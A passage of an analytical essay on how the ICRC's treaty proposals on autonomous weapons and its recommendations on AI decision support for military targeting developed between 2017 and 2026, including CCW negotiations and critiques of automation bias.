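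The restrictions closely match the 2020 report, where limits on targets, time and area come under the weapon's parameters, limits on situations come under the environment, and supervision has its own category. The ICRC names the report among the works on which it based its position. But in November 2018 it had already submitted an unsigned paper to the CCW proposing supervision, predictability and limits on tasks, targets, environments, time and space. Davison and Goussac helped organise these ideas in 2020, after the ICRC had published most of them.

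The ICRC's own papers and its advisers' signed work influenced each other. Davison wrote in his 2017 chapter that it drew on earlier ICRC papers. Two years later, in the technical paper he prepared, the ICRC listed that chapter as one of the places where it had published its legal views. Lawand, who headed the Arms Unit, peer-reviewed the 2020 report, although its preface describes the views as the authors' alone.

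These citations show that the ICRC used its advisers' work, but only drafts, minutes or the recollections of those involved could show who persuaded whom. There are no such citations for the decision to seek binding rules. The 2020 report left open what form the limits should take, and so did Davison's interview two months before the ICRC announced its position.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

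In March 2024 the ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text did not list it as a requirement, since specific limits could secure that control instead. The ICRC refined those limits in an October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and offered treaty language in its 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

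| Subject | ICRC, May 2021 | ICRC, October 2025 | ICRC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable AWS | Ban if people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain the effects | Ban if users cannot understand, predict and explain the functioning and effects; likely examples include AWS with machine learning and some swarms | Keep the states' draft ban on use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects |
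| AWS against people | Ban on AWS "designed or used to apply force against persons" | Ban on AWS "designed or used to target humans directly" | Ban on AWS triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or with a target profile representing people |
| Permitted targets | Limits "such as" military objectives by nature | "Only" military objectives by nature | Restore this limit to the draft |
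| Supervision | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | The same "to the maximum extent feasible"; otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Keep the draft's measures on human judgement and control |

The ICRC's limit on targets became stricter between 2021, when it gave military objectives by nature as an example of a possible limit, and 2025, when they were the only targets it would allow. The paper explains the choice by comparing two weapons. One designed to detect the sonar signature and shape of a military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one designed to detect utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

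The supervision requirement became less strict. The 2025 wording would permit a radar-hunting munition with no communication link if supervision was not feasible and the munition could destroy or neutralise itself. A precedent dates from 1907, when states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them. Self-destruction limits how long an unsupervised weapon remains dangerous, but it does not prevent a bad strike before then.

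The proposed ban on unpredictable AWS may have expanded the most. The ICRC treated machine learning as a likely source of opacity in 2021, and in 2025 it said that AWS incorporating machine learning would likely fall under the ban. A state that uses image recognition based on machine learning to find tanks could therefore have to give up a weapon that meets all the ICRC's limits on targets, time and place, unless it showed that users could predict and explain what the software does.

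The ICRC also took a position on what counts as an attack, which Davison's legal argument had left unclear. In its view, each engagement of a person or object is a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that any strike the weapon could make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it occurred. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. The works it cites include the 2021 SIPRI report that Goussac wrote with Boulanin and Bruun, so her work continued to inform the ICRC's after she had left.

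The case against anti-personnel AWS also changed. The 2025 paper leaves ethics outside its scope and relies mainly on IHL. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to fire it. Sending swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. Baker's objection to the dignity argument does not affect this reasoning. But a legal case that depends on the limits of sensors would weaken if sensors improved. The ICRC answers that no formula can capture these judgements.

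By August 2026 the ICRC was also arguing that police might use anti-personnel AWS, probably in breach of human rights law, and that criminals or terrorists might obtain them. For its proposed ban, it took the phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from the treaty on anti-personnel mines. The ban depends on what triggers the weapon rather than who dies, so an AWS could still attack a tank with a crew inside, because its target profile represents the tank. Basing the ban on the trigger makes it easier to apply but leaves part of the ethical objection unanswered, as Boulanin and colleagues had recognised when they mentioned crewed vehicles in 2020.

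The states' draft left out two of the ICRC's central demands, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The chair's text of December 2025 had still included the limit on targets. The ICRC wrote that the omissions significantly undermined the draft, but it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations and was willing to press for both demands later.

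On 25 August Gisel told reporters that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on all AWS, Larson reported for AFP in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). He named the same two categories as in 2021, unpredictable AWS and those that target people. The ICRC also kept much of its ethical vocabulary. In 2021 it had objected to replacing human decisions with "sensor, software and machine processes". According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert now said that anti-personnel AWS reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

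### Does existing law suffice?

The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that some states consider national measures sufficient. On this view, international humanitarian law already applies to every new weapon, prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires legal reviews. These rules would already keep a compliant state from using an autonomous weapon it could not direct at a lawful target, and states that ignore them would probably ignore a treaty too.

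The ICRC's own reasoning gives this objection some support. The ICRC describes its recommendations as "grounded in existing IHL principles and rules", and it wrote in 2025 that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of the limits. If so, a state could ask what a treaty would add.

The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and that a treaty would give them a shared interpretation. The 2025 paper gives examples. Canada and the United States are among the states that interpret a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium interpret it as surrender. Several states, including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess military advantage across an attack as a whole, which matters if one AWS makes many strikes. Engineers cannot write a single target profile that satisfies every interpretation. If anti-personnel AWS were banned,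 engineers would not have to encode surrender at all.

This reply is convincing where a treaty would clarify a disputed rule. It cannot justify the whole proposal, because in 2026 the ICRC described its specific prohibitions and restrictions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". An AWS attack on a military truck in an empty desert may be lawful today, but the ICRC would forbid it if the truck was not military by nature. To defend that rule, the ICRC must argue that a simple limit justifies giving up some lawful attacks. States accepted a similar trade-off when they banned anti-personnel mines outright, after deciding that restrictions had not protected civilians well enough.

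### The Review Conference of November 2026

The ICRC wanted states to negotiate in 2027. The expert group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but Løvold describes the result as heavily watered down. In October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

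The dispute over existing law carried over into the negotiating text. Løvold reports that, in one version, the new agreement would mainly "clarify" or "codify" current law and add new rules only "where necessary". That wording could have accommodated a common reading of IHL, but it would have made the ICRC's additional bans harder to obtain. States did not agree even to this wording. The mandate they finally accepted leaves open whether the instrument will be binding and mentions neither half of the ICRC's proposal.

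Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that talks will continue until 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Most states did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, a year after CCW states had agreed only to restrict them. The number of mine victims has since fallen sharply, but the ICRC concedes that some military powers still refuse to give up the weapon before their potential adversaries do.

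## AI that advises the people who decide

The treaty rules the ICRC wants for AWS would not cover decision support systems, which leave a person to decide whether to attack. These systems draw on data such as satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals, and several can work in sequence. In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, the ICRC described one that picks out possible targets in drone footage, another that recommends a weapon and a third that forecasts how the enemy will respond.

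Software is decision support when a person has to act on its output before anyone uses force. If the output itself starts the attack, the ICRC treats the system as an AWS, as it explained in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). The same image-recognition program could be part of either kind of system.

### Approving a target in seconds

Suppose a system searches drone footage and phone records for enemy fighters and sends an officer suggested targets, each with a photograph, a location and a confidence score. The officer has 20 seconds to approve or reject each one, and so could review 180 in an hour. This system is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person intervenes before every strike.

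It is less clear that the officer decides anything. To judge an attack, the officer needs to know why the system picked this person, what other intelligence exists and who is nearby. Twenty seconds may be enough if other staff have spent a day on those questions and the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. If nobody has checked, the officer has little information except the score. The ICRC calls someone in this position a "human rubber stamp", who launches an attack because the system recommended it, without assessing whether it is lawful. The officer remains legally responsible because, as Davison had argued, legal judgement cannot pass to a machine.

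Software can also narrow a decision before the officer sees it. For example, an officer who must choose between three suggested targets may never consider waiting. Geairon (2026) writes on the ICRC's blog that such software structures what decision-makers can "foresee, compare and justify".

The ICRC's proposed treaty ban on anti-personnel AWS would not apply to the system in this example, even though software picks out the people to attack. A state could even take a banned weapon outside the definition by adding an approval button. Any rule that closes this gap must address both whether a person is there and how well that person can judge the attack.

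### Does better information protect civilians?

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023) examine supporters' claims that decision support systems reduce civilian harm and give an advantage by speeding up decisions. They accept part of the first claim, because commanders must use information from all available sources, and software that quickly locates civilians could help them choose less harmful attacks.

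Stewart and Hinds first question the software's reliability, since its data may be biased or wrong, or an enemy may have tampered with it. An attacker could conceivably alter a targeting system so that it identified school buses as enemy vehicles. When one system feeds another, a small error at the start can grow at each stage until nobody can trace it. A system's behaviour can also change without explanation. They cite a study in which GPT-4's success rate on a mathematical problem fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in three months. The figures are of little use for judging current models, but an armed force would still need to know whether a system behaves as it did in tests a few months earlier.

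People may not catch these errors, because they tend to trust machines too much (automation bias). False AI results made even experienced radiologists less accurate. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles, and investigators found that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Patriot is a weapon system rather than a planning tool, so the case is evidence about over-trust in general. It is still troubling for decision support, because the main safeguard there is a person's willingness to disagree with the machine.

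### The cost of speed

Stewart and Hinds object more strongly to the claim about speed. Extra time lets commanders see and understand more and develop more options. Armed forces sometimes slow down deliberately for this reason, which is known as "tactical patience".

Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command said his forces had lacked time to develop a "pattern of life", a picture of who lives in and moves through an area, and when. Software cannot speed this up, because observers have to wait while people go about their day. Old footage would not have helped either, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people behaved.

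Supporters reply that AI can speed up the preparatory work and leave more time for the final decision. Stewart and Hinds answer that commanders and their staff come to understand a situation by making the plan. Someone who receives a finished plan from a machine may know little about the assumptions behind it. Delay also leaves time to warn civilians, who can then take shelter or leave, and to decide against using force.

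This is a good argument about planned attacks, but it is weaker when delay is itself harmful, for example when rockets are already falling on a town. The military doctrine that Stewart and Hinds quote recommends taking time if "there is no advantage to acting more quickly", and armed forces buy these systems because they expect such an advantage. The Kabul strike supports the claim that haste is dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI would have made the haste worse.

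### What precaution requires of a commander

Six months later Hinds, writing in a personal capacity, asked in *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* what the law expects of a commander who uses such a system. IHL requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including searches, defensive preparations and the housing of troops. The duty may therefore apply to software that has nothing to do with choosing targets.

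Commanders must also base their decisions on the information reasonably available from all sources, and must actively look for it. Some military manuals call this the "best possible intelligence". AI could help by processing more sources than a staff could read. Hinds cites an argument that IHL might require a force that has a decision support system to use it when feasible.

But the commander first has to ask whether the system suits the task. Hinds expects AI to do better at estimating a weapon's effects, because tests and simulations provide plenty of data and the goal is clear. It would do poorly at inferring the purpose of a person's act. Predictions about the enemy are also less reliable than predictions about one's own forces, because there is less data on the enemy and the enemy tries to deceive. A system that worked in one conflict may fail in another, or later in the same one.

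Hinds explains the problem of opaque output by comparing it with a no-strike list, a register of places that a force must not attack. The list helps to protect a hospital that appears on it, but a force cannot assume that an unlisted building is a military objective, because most civilian buildings are never listed and the list may be out of date. An AI system has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it may draw on more datasets than any user can check. Hinds suggests that users should know which data the system relies on and how heavily it weights them, and that some data, such as no-strike lists, may need to override the rest.

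She doubts that a commander could reasonably rely on one system alone, especially in a planned attack. The commander should check its output against different kinds of intelligence, because two sources that share an error will agree with each other. If the commander doesn't, a later assessment of the decision must consider what other information was reasonably available. A commander who is short of time or trusts the system too much may fail in this duty by not looking for that information.

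Hinds applied this test in her May 2024 interview with Swissinfo. Israeli intelligence sources had told reporters that software called Lavender had identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, with an error margin of 10%, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes if applied to the whole list. Hinds declined to comment on the case because the ICRC discusses conduct in current wars confidentially with the parties. For any attack that used AI, she said, one could ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to rely on the output and whether the commander took all feasible precautions. She also doubted that technology would make war more humane, and recalled that people had made similar claims for chemical weapons and drones.

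### From expert workshops to ICRC recommendations

The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, which studies humanitarian law and human rights, held two workshops for experts on AI in decisions to use force. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* describes the consultation as a response to growing awareness that military AI goes well beyond autonomous weapons. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the academy, drafted the report, and Davison and Hinds contributed, according to the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). The academy said the aim was a "preliminary understanding" of the challenges and risks. The ICRC later cited the report for the finding that over-trust is particularly strong under pressure.

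Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, drew practical measures from this report and from a study the ICRC had commissioned from a consultant. Users should be able to understand and question the output, compare it with data from another source and take time to think. Armed forces may need to confine a system to clearly defined tasks or certain contexts. Zhou and Greipl urge particular caution with software that recommends a course of action or predicts how dangerous a person is. Relying on such output in a decision to use force might be unlawful, depending on the training data. They also suggest constraints on systems that keep learning during use.

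The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* has an annex with 16 preliminary recommendations on decision support. Most develop points that the ICRC or its advisers had already made.

| Recommendation | Earlier texts | Submission of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep judgement with people | ICRC, 2019: AI should "augment human decision-makers, not replace them"; Stewart and Hinds, 2023: it may "inform but cannot displace" judgement | Systems must not "impair or displace" human decision-making |
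| Leave time to think | ICRC, 2019: decisions at "human speed"; Stewart and Hinds, 2023: tactical patience | Consider slowing some stages on purpose |
| Check the output | Stewart and Hinds, 2023: compare several sources; Hinds, April 2024: relying on one system is unlikely to be reasonable | Output must not be the sole basis for a legal assessment |
| Review legality | Zhou and Greipl, August 2024: include decision support in weapons reviews | States must do so, and update the review when the system or its use changes |
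| Protect civilians directly | Stewart and Hinds, 2023: tools that detect civilians or protective emblems | Invest in data on civilians and how operations affect them |

The general principles first appeared in the 2019 paper, which was unsigned but cites Davison's 2017 chapter and, on testing, a post Goussac had published seven weeks earlier. The practical advice came later, and some of it first appeared under advisers' names. Stewart and Hinds recommended "tactical patience" in October 2023, and the ICRC adopted the term in its 2024 report and used it again in 2025. Stewart, a former army officer, is a plausible source for the military term.

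The submission's recommendation on legal reviews repeats a phrase from Zhou and Greipl, who wanted states to consider reviewing all AI used in decisions to use force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". This looks like even better evidence of influence, but the ICRC also lists its own 2024 comments on the consultant's study among its sources, so Zhou may have been repeating wording that the organisation had already agreed. Not every idea was adopted. The 16 recommendations contain no separate limit on systems that keep learning. The ICRC asks developers to retest a system after a modification that alters its function, which is hard to apply to software that modifies itself continuously.

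### Why the ICRC regulates advice and bans some weapons

In 2021 the ICRC called for treaty bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel AWS, but for decision support it mostly recommends conditions of use. This is because an officer who receives a recommendation can examine that particular target before ordering an attack, and training, time and other sources of information can improve the officer's judgement. The user of an AWS cannot judge the particular target, even with these aids, because nobody has identified it yet.

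Decision support ranges from planning supplies to drawing up lists of people to attack, so a general ban would prohibit many harmless uses. The ICRC told the UN in 2025 that the form of any new measures may depend on how the AI is used.

It did rule out using these systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons, or to produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Neither exclusion covers cases where an officer has 20 seconds to approve each strike.

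Some campaigners want stricter limits. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They write for Article 36, a group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews. In June 2026 a coalition went further, arguing that AI should not "recommend, prioritise or support human targeting", according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026). Such a ban would directly address the problem of people rubber-stamping AI recommendations. Read literally, though, it might also prohibit software that warns an officer about children near a human target.

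In November 2026 the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026). This general principle is broad enough to include AI that gives advice, but it does not specify how much time or information an officer needs.

### The case for using these systems

Despite its warnings, the ICRC made a good case for decision support in its 2025 submission. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill, and commanders treat the estimate as one source of information when they judge proportionality. AI could also collect online reports of where civilians are, track their movements, recognise protective emblems and compare the effects of different weapons.

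Before a planned strike on an ammunition depot in a city, software might find several online posts showing that displaced families have moved into the building next door, and a simulation might indicate that a smaller bomb would leave that building standing. The staff might have missed the posts among thousands of others. A commander who had such a tool and ignored it would find it hard to claim to have taken all feasible precautions.

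The advisers' concerns limit this case but do not defeat it. It is convincing for software that warns of civilians or models a bomb's effects, because engineers can test the results and a false alarm usually only wastes time. It is much less convincing for software that recommends people to attack, because a false result can kill someone and the judgment often depends on that person's intentions.

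A warning system can also mislead, because a screen that shows no civilians may only mean that the system has no data about them. Similarly, a building's absence from a no-strike list does not prove that it may be attacked. The ICRC noted in 2024 that armed forces were building datasets to identify targets, but that it was unclear whether they were investing as much in identifying what they must not attack. Casualty estimates carry a different risk. Proportionality requires a commander to judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive, which an estimate alone cannot settle. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), which follows the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to AI, warns that over-reliance on models may displace this judgement.

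Neither the submission nor the advisers' articles compare civilian deaths in attacks planned with and without these systems. The ICRC wrote only that careful use "may" reduce risks, and Stewart and Hinds argued largely from other fields and older weapons. The ICRC is more pessimistic in *Frequently asked questions*, a more recent page about military AI, where it states that new technologies of warfare "often increase risks and cause significant harm", again without figures. Armed forces could produce better evidence by running exercises in which some staffs plan an attack with the software and others plan the same attack without it. To measure over-trust, the organisers would have to include cases in which the software was wrong.
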